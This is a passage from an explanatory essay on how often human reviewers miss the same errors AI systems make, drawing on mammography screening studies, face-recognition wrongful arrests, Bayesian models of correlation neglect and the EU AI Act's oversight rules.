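Some research supports showing people evidence without a verdict. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, search results alone improved accuracy without the harm that came from adding the program's verdict, although the benefit later disappeared. The nursing study suggests that leaving out the verdict is the important part. Participants could see notes on the relevant data beside the AI system's prediction, but the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed any effect the notes had. Explanations can even increase reliance. The handbook chapter cites research in which people who learned why an aid made mistakes were more likely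 to follow it.

Other proposals have not been tested. Alberdi and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting made-up cases with wrong prompts, to remind readers of the kinds of mistakes the aid makes. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. She and her colleagues are developing training for teachers based on this idea.

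Agarwal and colleagues reach a more radical conclusion. They argue that unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI system's predictions correctly with their own information, each case should usually go to either a radiologist or the system, and rarely to a radiologist using the system. Radiologists would then judge their cases without the system's influence, but nobody would check the cases the system decided alone.

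## Records from breast screening and police face searches

Records from systems in use usually leave out cases where a person and the system make the same mistake. Someone is likely to look into a case if the two disagree, but nobody has a reason to reopen it if both are wrong in the same way.

Undiscovered errors can make a reviewer look far better than she is. In the invented table of 1,000 items, the model makes 140 errors, and the reviewer catches 88 and misses 52. If nobody discovers those 52, she appears to have caught every error. If one in ten is discovered, she appears to have missed 5 of 93 known errors, or about 5%, when she actually missed 37%.

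Breast screening is a partial exception, because a cancer that everyone missed will often cause symptoms later. Doctors call it an *interval cancer* if they diagnose it after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Cancer registries record these diagnoses, so researchers can check whether an AI system would have flagged the earlier mammogram.

### Running AI on stored mammograms

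Researchers run an AI system on mammograms that radiologists judged years ago. The system scores each screening, and the researchers choose the score above which a screening counts as flagged. They then use the registry to find out which women had cancer. The radiologists never saw the AI system's output, so these studies of real patients measure whether the same cases are difficult for both.

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, used Norwegian screenings from 2004 to 2021 and flagged the 3% with the highest scores. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, tested a different system on 257,671 screenings from southern Denmark. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and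 clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on mammograms from 115,973 women in England. Their results give the following counts, in which "missed by radiologists" means that the cancer appeared between rounds:

| | Norway | Southern Denmark | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by radiologists and flagged by AI | 4,871 | 1,162 | about 800 |
| Found only by radiologists | 1,106 | 317 | about 76 |
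| Flagged only by AI | 344 | 139 | 84 |
| Missed by both | 1,468 | 423 | 252 |
| Radiologists' miss rate where AI missed | 57% | 57% | 77% |
| Radiologists' miss rate where AI flagged | 7% | 11% | 10% |

In all three programmes, radiologists missed a far larger share of the cancers that the AI system missed than of those it detected. If their errors in Norway had been independent, the radiologists and the AI system would have missed about 600 of the same cancers, but they missed 1,468.

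The overlap between AI and human errors depends on the threshold for flagging a screening. When Hovda and colleagues set the AI system to flag 1% of screenings, it missed 3,847 cancers, and radiologists had missed 43% of those. When they set it to flag 10%, it missed 1,551, and radiologists had missed 72% of those. A more sensitive setting leaves fewer errors for people to correct, but people correct a smaller share of them.

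These figures describe whole screening programmes, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and others settle disagreements. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) compared a fourth AI system with the first radiologist alone. Each found about 64% of the 2,033 cancers, but they disagreed on 23% of them. About 510 cancers were therefore missed by both, which means the radiologist missed 69% of the cancers the AI system missed and 18% of those it found. Radiologists also disagree with each other. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that 23% of the cancers found by Norwegian screening were spotted by only one of the two radiologists, a figure that excludes interval cancers.

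The AI systems also missed some cancers that were plain to radiologists. Hovda and colleagues found 12 cancers where both radiologists had rated the screening at least moderately suspicious, but the AI system had placed it among the 70% least likely to show cancer. One possible reason is that people and software use different parts of the image. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms by varying amounts and compared how this affected ten radiologists and neural networks. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring made the networks less accurate but did not affect the radiologists, so the networks must have relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored. Much of that detail lay outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious.

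### Not every interval cancer is a mistake

Some interval cancers grow after the screening, and others are present but invisible on a mammogram. Radiologists can estimate how many are of these two kinds by looking at the old images again. They did this for 119 Swiss cases in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), and saw no sign of cancer in 69%. They judged that the other 31% might have been missed. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, a British study, reports that 13% were missed among its own patients and about 20% in the national programme.

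If a cancer doesn't show on the scan, neither the radiologist nor the AI system could have found it, yet both count as wrong. This inflates the error gap, just as a wrong reference answer does.

The AI system can also get credit for a cancer it didn't find, for example if it flags a harmless shadow in a woman who develops cancer elsewhere in the breast. Kelly and colleagues checked the interval cancers that Google's system flagged and found that it had marked the correct breast in 88% of cases but the exact lesion in only 58%.

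A rough correction for both problems shrinks the Norwegian gap from 50 percentage points to 21. The correction assumes that 31% of the interval cancers were visible, as in the Swiss review, and that 58% of the AI system's flags on interval cancers were in the right place. Under these assumptions, radiologists would have missed 25% of the visible cancers that the AI system missed and 4% of those it found.

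| Share of interval cancers that were visible | Radiologists' miss rate where AI missed | Radiologists' miss rate where AI found the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 25% | 4% |
| 20% | 13% | 4% |
| 13% | 3% | 4% |

At the lowest estimate, the gap disappears. That estimate is probably too low for Norway, because women are screened every three years in Britain but every two in Norway, so new cancers have more time to appear between screenings in Britain. The correction also uses figures from other countries and another AI system. Still, it suggests that most of the apparent overlap could come from cancers that nobody could have seen.

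Counting only interval cancers also misses some real mistakes. A slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms before the next screening. Radiologists then find it at that screening, and the registry records it as a success. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and found 789 cancers of this kind, more than twice the number of interval cancers. Google's system had flagged 25% of them at the earlier screening. Some of these cancers won't have been visible at the earlier screening either.

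Kühl and colleagues describe a further bias, which favours radiologists. When a radiologist recalls a woman, she has further tests, which are likely to find any cancer. When only the AI system flags her, she has no further tests, because the study takes place years later. If she has a cancer that isn't found during the follow-up period, the flag counts as a false alarm.

### Cancers that people noticed and dismissed

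Some missed cancers had looked suspicious to a radiologist at screening. In Norway, two radiologists each score the breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high probability of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a meeting. Of the 344 interval cancers that the AI system flagged, both radiologists had scored 226 as negative, and at least one had been suspicious of the other 118. In 60 of these 118, one radiologist had given a 2 and the other a 1, and the programme had recalled only eight of those women.

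This matters for predictions of what AI could add. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second of two human readers with Google's system. Together, a person and the AI system detected 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had detected. But someone has to decide what to do when the person and the AI system disagree, and there were 60% more of these decisions in the simulation. Some of the 231 cancers would probably be missed at that stage, especially where the AI system had marked the wrong spot.

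The people making those decisions would also have good reason to dismiss most flags. In the Norwegian study, the 3% of screenings with the highest scores included about 25,300 with no known cancer, or roughly 74 for every interval cancer. Radiologists had already recalled some of these women, but a reader who got used to dismissing the other flags could easily dismiss a real cancer too.

### What a randomised trial adds

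Retrospective studies can't show how radiologists behave when they can see the AI system's output. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this in routine screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results for interval cancers. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, the system's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the system also helped them detect cancers.

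HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases compared with 93. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result in both groups.

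This is good evidence that the whole arrangement works at least as well as the old one, with less reading, but it is weak evidence on whether people and the AI system miss the same cancers. The AI system would reduce 93 interval cancers to 82 if it helped radiologists find 11 cancers they would otherwise have missed and led them to miss no others, but also if it helped them find 40 and led them to miss 29 others.

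An interval cancer in the AI group can also arise in several ways. The system may have given the mammogram a low score, so only one radiologist read it and saw no cancer. The system may have flagged the cancer, but the radiologist dismissed it. Or the mammogram may have shown no sign of cancer. The overall rate combines all three cases.

To separate them, researchers could run the same AI system on the stored mammograms of the women screened without it, then compare how often radiologists in each group missed the cancers that the system scored low. Because the women were assigned at random, a higher miss rate in the AI group would reflect either the system's influence or the loss of the second reader. With only 82 and 93 interval cancers, many of them invisible, even this trial might be too small to detect a difference.

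### How a database search finds lookalikes

Errors arise differently in police face searches than in breast screening. The software compares a photograph of a suspect with every face in a database and returns the most similar ones. If the suspect isn't in the database, every face it returns is wrong, and was selected because it looks like the suspect.

Larger databases tend to contain closer lookalikes. Suppose that one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to fool an officer. A database of 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of containing such a person, but a database of a million will contain about ten. Software that ranks faces by similarity will tend to put them at the top of its list. An officer who would almost never confuse two strangers chosen at random could then face a list of people who might fool her.

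White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of this kind. The lists came from software that the Australian Passport Office used to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had up to 18 seconds to pick out the applicant's photograph or say it was absent.

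| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the first two groups. The review staff had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, but those with longer service were no more accurate. The specialists did much better, mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. There were only seven specialists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and they may have been better at the task before any training.

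Part of the difficulty came from ageing, since the older photographs of adults were taken almost ten years earlier. But ageing can only make the applicant harder to recognise, and people also made many errors when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues conclude that faces software chooses from a huge database are easier to mistake for the applicant than faces researchers choose from a small one. This fits the comparison of people and two models, where people accepted only 4.8% of false matches among preset pairs. But the tasks differ in other ways, and White and colleagues didn't test people on randomly chosen faces.

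Another of their results is consistent with this, though they hadn't set out to test it. People did slightly worse with White applicants than with others (48.1% correct compared with 52.3%), the reverse of what earlier studies of face matching suggest. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are White, so the software had more White faces to choose from and may have found closer lookalikes for White applicants.

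The more recent experiment by Edakoth and colleagues also found that people accept a larger share of the false matches that pass a strict threshold. Taking the top few faces from a million has much the same effect as setting a strict threshold. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* also studied passport staff, using the same kind of list to examine which staff should do the work and how to select them.

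The passport experiment doesn't give an error rate for police work. The applicant was present in half of the lists, while only about one passport application in 400 may be fraudulent. Nobody knows how often a police suspect is in the database. Officers can also take longer than 18 seconds, but they may see the software's similarity score, which could add automation bias to an already hard task.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

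British police arrested Alvi Choudhury after officers accepted a false match from a face search. His solicitor, Gould (2026), writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the officers who reviewed the match seem to have noticed only that both men were of Asian appearance and to have overlooked clear differences between them. When other officers came to interview Choudhury, they quickly agreed that he wasn't the man in the picture. Police released him after almost ten hours in custody.

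Gould represents Choudhury, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the case shows that a false match can pass a human check and lead to an arrest. It also suggests that the match would not have fooled everybody. But the officers who rejected it met Choudhury in person and had not approved the match themselves, so the case can't show whether the first officers were misled by the resemblance, influenced by the software or careless.

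One case also can't show how often this happens, and collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't help much. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* refers to more than a dozen known cases in the United States. Police accepted a false match in every one, because otherwise there would have been no arrest. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many false matches officers rejected, and those don't lead to lawsuits.

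The known cases are probably only some of the total, because a person under arrest may never learn that software was involved. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* describes a case in Louisiana that ended in a $200,000 settlement. None of the police affidavits for the arrest warrants mentioned face recognition, and they referred only to "a credible source".

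A second human check may not reveal the mistake either. Police sometimes put the software's match in a photo line-up with five other people and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. The ACLU of Minnesota, which campaigns on the issue, describes several wrongful arrests in which the witness chose the false match. The software had selected that person from a large database because he looked like the culprit, and the other five probably looked less like the culprit than he did. The same resemblance could have misled both the software and the witness, though the witness's choice may have seemed like independent confirmation.

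White and colleagues suggest measuring what ordinary records miss by slipping cases with known answers into the lists that staff check at work. They had in mind passport lists that contain a genuine match. A police force could do the same with searches for people known not to be in the database, and count how often officers accept one of the faces the software returns.

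## What shared errors mean for human review of automated decisions

The most important figure for human review of an AI system's decisions is how often reviewers are right when the system is wrong. If people and the system tend to fail on the same items, a review planned around people's overall accuracy will stop fewer errors than expected.

### How many errors get past both

The share of items on which an error gets past both the model and the reviewer is

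P(both wrong) = P(model wrong) × P(person wrong when the model is wrong)

In the invented table of 1,000 items, if the person made errors at her overall rate of 14% on the items the model gets wrong, both would be wrong on about 20 items. Her error rate on those items is 37%, so both are wrong on 52. In the aided version, where she sees the model's answers first, the number rises to 97.

Shared errors mean that the model has to be more accurate. Suppose an organisation can tolerate 20 undetected errors in 1,000 decisions. If the reviewer's errors were independent of the model's, a model that is wrong 14% of the time would be good enough. But if the reviewer misses 37% of the model's errors, the model can be wrong only about 5% of the time. Even 5% may be too high, because developers may find it easiest to remove the errors that people notice, and reviewers would then miss a larger share of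 the rest.

Noticing an error is also different from correcting it. The person and the model disagree on 176 items in the table, and each is right on 88 of them. If her answer always replaces the model's, the final decisions contain 140 errors, the same number as before the review. The total falls to 52 only if someone settles every disagreement correctly, for example by ordering another test or phoning the customer.

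### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer may also misjudge how much evidence the model's agreement provides. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study people who treat an AI system's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

One of their examples involves a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. In a modified version of the example, half of the doctor's false alarms are also false alarms by the AI system, perhaps because both misread the same shadow on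 a scan. If they still detect real cases independently, the chance after two flags is only about 9%, but a doctor who ignored the overlap would still believe it was 83%.

In the paper's general model, a person estimates a number, such as the size of a tumour, from several equally reliable clues. The AI system averages its own clues and tells her the result. The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that she already has. She knows how accurate the AI is but takes all its clues to be new, so she counts the shared ones twice. Her average squared error is then

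1/T + 2λA/T²

A is the number of clues the AI has, and T is that number plus the number of clues she has and the number that her general knowledge is worth. The first term is what her error would be if all the clues were new, and the second is the error that overlap adds.

Suppose she has six clues, her general knowledge counts as another six, and she already has two thirds of whatever clues the AI has. In the table, 100 is her error without the AI.

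| AI's clues | Clues she already has | AI alone | Person with AI, counting shared clues twice | Person with AI, counting each clue once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 133 | 101 | 92 |
| 6 | 4 | 100 | 96 | 86 |
| 9 | 6 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

The reviewer does slightly worse with the weakest AI, even though it has a clue she lacks. With the middle one, she does better than either could alone. The strongest AI would do better without her.

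Amin and colleagues prove that any AI improves the estimates of a person like this if she already has less than half of its clues. For a weak AI, each extra clue lowers the first term of the formula by about 1/T² and raises the second by about 2λ/T², where λ is the share of the AI's clues she already has. The two changes cancel out when λ is one half. Above one half, the AI helps only if it is strong enough, which in this example means having more than four clues. If she already has more than 75% of its clues, it is always best to use either the person alone or the AI alone.

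The paper concludes that, unless people get better at using AI, a sufficiently capable system will always do better alone than a person using its advice. But this holds only if the AI keeps gaining clues, and the paper's model allows for information the AI can't get, such as a doctor's observations at the bedside. If the AI could never have more than ten clues, and the doctor already had one of them, she would do better with its advice than it would alone, even if she counted the shared clue twice.

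This result is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues report no experiment. The main evidence for correlation neglect in this setting comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists ignored the overlap but also gave the AI too little weight. Participants in the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) showed a similar reluctance, relying on their first assessments although the AI was often more accurate. Amin and colleagues' model leaves out this underweighting, which can partly offset the effect of ignoring the overlap. In the first row of the table, a person who gave the AI half the weight its accuracy warranted would score 97 instead of 101.

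### When a person can be sure that AI advice helps

Even someone who reasons perfectly may be unable to benefit from an AI system if she doesn't know how accurate it is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a scientist who predicts the results of experiments. She can get as many predictions as she likes from an AI system and compare them with her own, but running the experiments to find out which predictions are right is expensive. She therefore knows how her predictions relate to the truth and to the AI's predictions, but not how closely the AI's predictions match the truth.

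She wants to use the AI in a way that reduces her average squared error whichever of the possibilities is true. In Byun and Wilder's method, she works out what the AI would usually predict given her own prediction, and subtracts this from what it actually predicts. The remainder is the part of the AI's prediction that hers doesn't explain. She then adds a small, fixed fraction of this remainder to her prediction.

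They prove that this is certain to help if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. Their proof assumes normally distributed errors, but they extend the result to a wider class of cases.

With positively correlated errors, a guarantee is still possible but harder to get. Rearranging their condition shows that the AI's predictions must have a higher covariance with the truth than with her predictions (once she has scaled these correctly). Otherwise the AI may mostly be repeating her mistakes. Suppose her predictions explain half of the variation in the results, and she is sure that the AI's predictions have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the results. The paper's formula then gives the following guarantees:

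| Correlation between her errors and the AI's, at worst | Guaranteed reduction in her squared error |
|---|---|
| −0.31 | 18% |
| 0 | 4.5% |
| 0.21 | 0.5% |
| 0.31 or more | None |

She is guaranteed only to do better with the AI than without it. The AI alone might do even better, whereas Amin and colleagues require the combination to beat both the person alone and the AI alone.

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts.

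The second figure probably exaggerates how far people and models make the same mistakes. Two forecasters who both give a 50% chance to an unpredictable event will have identical errors whatever happens, though neither has made a mistake. The human forecasts also have an average squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25 on yes/no questions. Rescaling the forecasts before combining them reduced this to 0.154, but such poor raw scores make the correlation hard to interpret.

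The researchers also tried to make the model's errors differ from people's by changing its instructions, for example by asking it to look for what others might have missed. The correlation between the errors became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task. Telling the model to take a contrarian view of the survey experiments changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The resulting forecasts were less accurate on their own but more useful as a second opinion. Combining them with people's forecasts reduced human error by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% under the ordinary instructions.

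### Which items to send to people

Suppose the model's chance of error on an item is m, the person's is h, and her answer is final. The gain from having her judge the item is the chance that only the model is wrong minus the chance that only she is wrong:

m(1 − h) − h(1 − m) = m − h

An organisation should therefore send the reviewer the items on which the model is most likely to do worse than she would, which may not be the items on which the model is least reliable. In the original example, the person and the model have the same chance of error on every item, so no way of choosing which items to send her can improve accuracy. This helps explain why choosing between human and model answers by confidence failed on most of the safety and reasoning tasks.

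The calculation changes if disagreements go to someone with better evidence. A review is then useful when the reviewer notices the model's error, which happens with probability m(1 − h). In the example, this is 25% for a hard item and about 5% for an easy one, so hard items are well worth reviewing even though the reviewer is no better at them than the model.

Confidence-based review also misses the errors a model makes when it is confident. Suppose the model is unsure about the 200 hard items and confident about the 800 easy ones, and people review only the hard ones. They catch 50 of the 100 errors there, but nobody checks the easy items, where the model makes another 40 errors and a reviewer would have caught 38. Catching those 38 would take 800 more reviews and produce 38 mistaken objections, so reviewing every easy item may not be worthwhile. But these are obvious mistakes, and an organisation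 may find it difficult to explain why nobody caught them.

Peters and colleagues explain that a model can be confidently wrong because its training data is biased or because it draws too simple a line between categories. A model can also have low confidence on an item that people find easy, because of its own weaknesses. Their program for predicting human errors avoids this problem. Audits of music search ratings were 40% more efficient when they started with the ratings the program scored as most likely to be wrong. Such a program estimates h, and an organisation could combine that with an estimate of m to decide which items people should judge.

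### When a second reviewer helps

How much a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. The earlier calculation for a panel of five showed that a majority vote barely reduces the share of model errors that people miss. A rule that lets any reviewer block a decision does much better:

| Reviewers, any of whom can object | Model errors that nobody catches, out of 140 | Correct model answers that someone rejects, out of 860 |
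|---|---|---|
| One | 52 | 88 |
| Two | 25 | 149 |
| Three | 13 | 196 |

If the reviewers' errors were independent of each other and of the model's, two reviewers would miss only about three of the model's errors. They miss 25 because both have trouble with the same hard items. The second reviewer still halves undetected errors but raises mistaken objections by more than two thirds. That may be worthwhile before an arrest, where a mistaken objection causes a delay and an undetected error gets the wrong person arrested, but it would not be for sorting customer emails.

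These figures assume that reviewers judge alone. A second reviewer who copies the first adds nothing. If both reviewers see the model's answer, they may follow it and make the same mistake. A second reviewer with different training or information may help more than the table suggests, because they will find different items hard.

### Auditing with unaided judgements

An organisation can estimate how many errors get past its reviewers without rechecking everything. If it settles disagreements properly, it already knows about the 88 model errors that the reviewer caught, so it only needs to recheck a random sample of the 824 items on which the reviewer and the model agreed.

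In a sample of 200 items on which the model and the reviewer agreed, an auditor would expect to find about 13 errors. Allowing for chance, this would suggest that both were wrong on between 24 and 80 items in total, and that the reviewer misses between 21% and 48% of the model's errors. That range is wide, but it would rule out the 14% that her overall error rate suggests. Estimating the share she misses is harder when the model is accurate. If the model is wrong on 1% of items and the reviewer misses 37% of those errors, a sample of 200 agreed items will contain fewer than one error on average.

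The auditor should establish the correct answers without seeing the reviewer's decisions or the model's output, and should use extra evidence where possible. An auditor who looks only at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

To find out whether the model's output is causing reviewers' errors, the organisation can hide it on a random selection of live cases until the reviewer has recorded an answer. Auditors can then compare how often reviewers are wrong on cases the model got wrong, with and without its output in view. The reviewer can look at the output afterwards and change her answer, so the people affected by the decision still benefit from both her judgement and the model's output.

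Random selection is important because, if managers hide the output only on cases they consider suitable for people, a lower miss rate may just mean that those cases were easier.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including some in policing, employment and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rules on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and "remain aware" of automation bias.

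This addresses a real problem, but experiments have found that warning people about the problem doesn't reliably prevent it. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch a system's errors, so an organisation could comply without knowing whether its overseers catch most of them or very few.

The Article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes software that identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Any one of them can therefore block it, as in the table of reviewers. The rule covers false matches that would lead to action, but not matches that the software misses.

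The protection the Article gives depends partly on whether "separately" means that the two people must not see each other's answers, or only that each must carry out a check. Under either reading, the Article does not require them to judge the photographs before they know that the software has matched them. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and that person will probably have seen the match already. An organisation that wanted more independent checks could mix the matched pair with pairs that the software had rejected and ask each person to judge them all.

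The two-person rule also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police searches, where a false match can lead to an arrest, may therefore go ahead without it.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, gives 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk uses that includes biometric identification. The National Law Review gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

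The delay leaves time to add measurement. The amendment on EUR-Lex gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems after they go on sale. The template could include the share of errors that human overseers miss in a random sample of decisions.

### When the reviewers also train the model

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, so that a model becomes more likely to give answers people approve of. If raters make mistakes on the same items as the model, they will approve some of its errors, and the training will reinforce those errors.

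In the example, raters would reject 95% of the model's errors on easy items but only half of those on hard ones. Suppose the training removes all the easy errors and leaves the hard ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors in 1,000 items | 140 | 100 |
| Share that a reviewer misses | 37% | 50% |
| Errors that get past both | 52 | 50 |

The model looks much better, but almost as many errors get past the reviewer as before. This could happen unintentionally, because the developers would be removing exactly the errors that people can see.

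The effect is worse on items that more than half of people get wrong, because most raters would approve the wrong answer and reject the right one. Collecting more ratings would only make a wrong majority more likely. Random mistakes do less damage because they tend to cancel out, which may be why the CIFAR-10 classifiers became more accurate than the people who had labelled their training data.

Both theoretical papers recommend training AI to supply what people lack. Amin and colleagues suggest training a system to predict the part of the answer that human information doesn't explain. This requires correct answers from a source other than the usual raters, such as the cancer registries used to evaluate screening. In tasks where human opinion is the only standard, developers have no direct way to find the errors that nearly everyone makes.

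### Should models make the same mistakes as people?

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems' errors should resemble people's. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues argue that models with human-like errors are more trustworthy, and propose using their similarity measures as a training goal. One reason they give is that similar errors may indicate similar ways of processing information. They cite research in which making a vision model's internal workings more like the brain's made it more robust. If human-like processing prevents errors in unfamiliar conditions, it could be worth having even if the remaining errors are harder for people to catch.

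A model's errors are also easier to anticipate when it struggles with the same items as people, because a user can look at an item and judge whether it is safe to hand over. Byun and Wilder, by contrast, want developers to optimise models for information that complements human judgement, because people gain little from advice that repeats their own mistakes.

Which approach is better depends on when people get involved. In the 1,000-item example, the model makes 140 errors whether its 200 hard items are the same as people's or all different.

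| How people are involved | Undetected model errors if hard items are the same | Undetected model errors if hard items differ |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the 200 items they find hard, and nobody checks the other 800 | 40 | 130 |
| A person checks all 1,000 items | 52 | about 12 |

Human-like errors are therefore preferable when people choose which tasks to delegate and don't check the results, provided they can recognise hard items. If a person checks every result, errors unlike those people make are preferable. Either kind could be preferable when people delegate some tasks and check a sample of the rest.

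The argument that human-like errors make a model easier to trust is weaker when a person checks every result. A reviewer may well trust a model that makes the same mistakes she would, because its answers will seem reasonable to her, but those are the mistakes she is least able to catch.

How serious the errors are can also matter. A model that calls a bear a book may be easy to correct, but if nobody is checking, calling it a cat may do less harm. (In a wildlife park it might do more.)

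It may be possible to get some of both advantages. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues also propose *class-level error similarity*, which compares the wrong labels that two systems tend to give to each category, whether or not they fail on the same items. A model could mistake wolves for dogs about as often as people do, but in different photographs. People would know what kind of mistake to expect from it, and a reviewer looking at a photograph the model got wrong would still have a good chance of recognizing the wolf.
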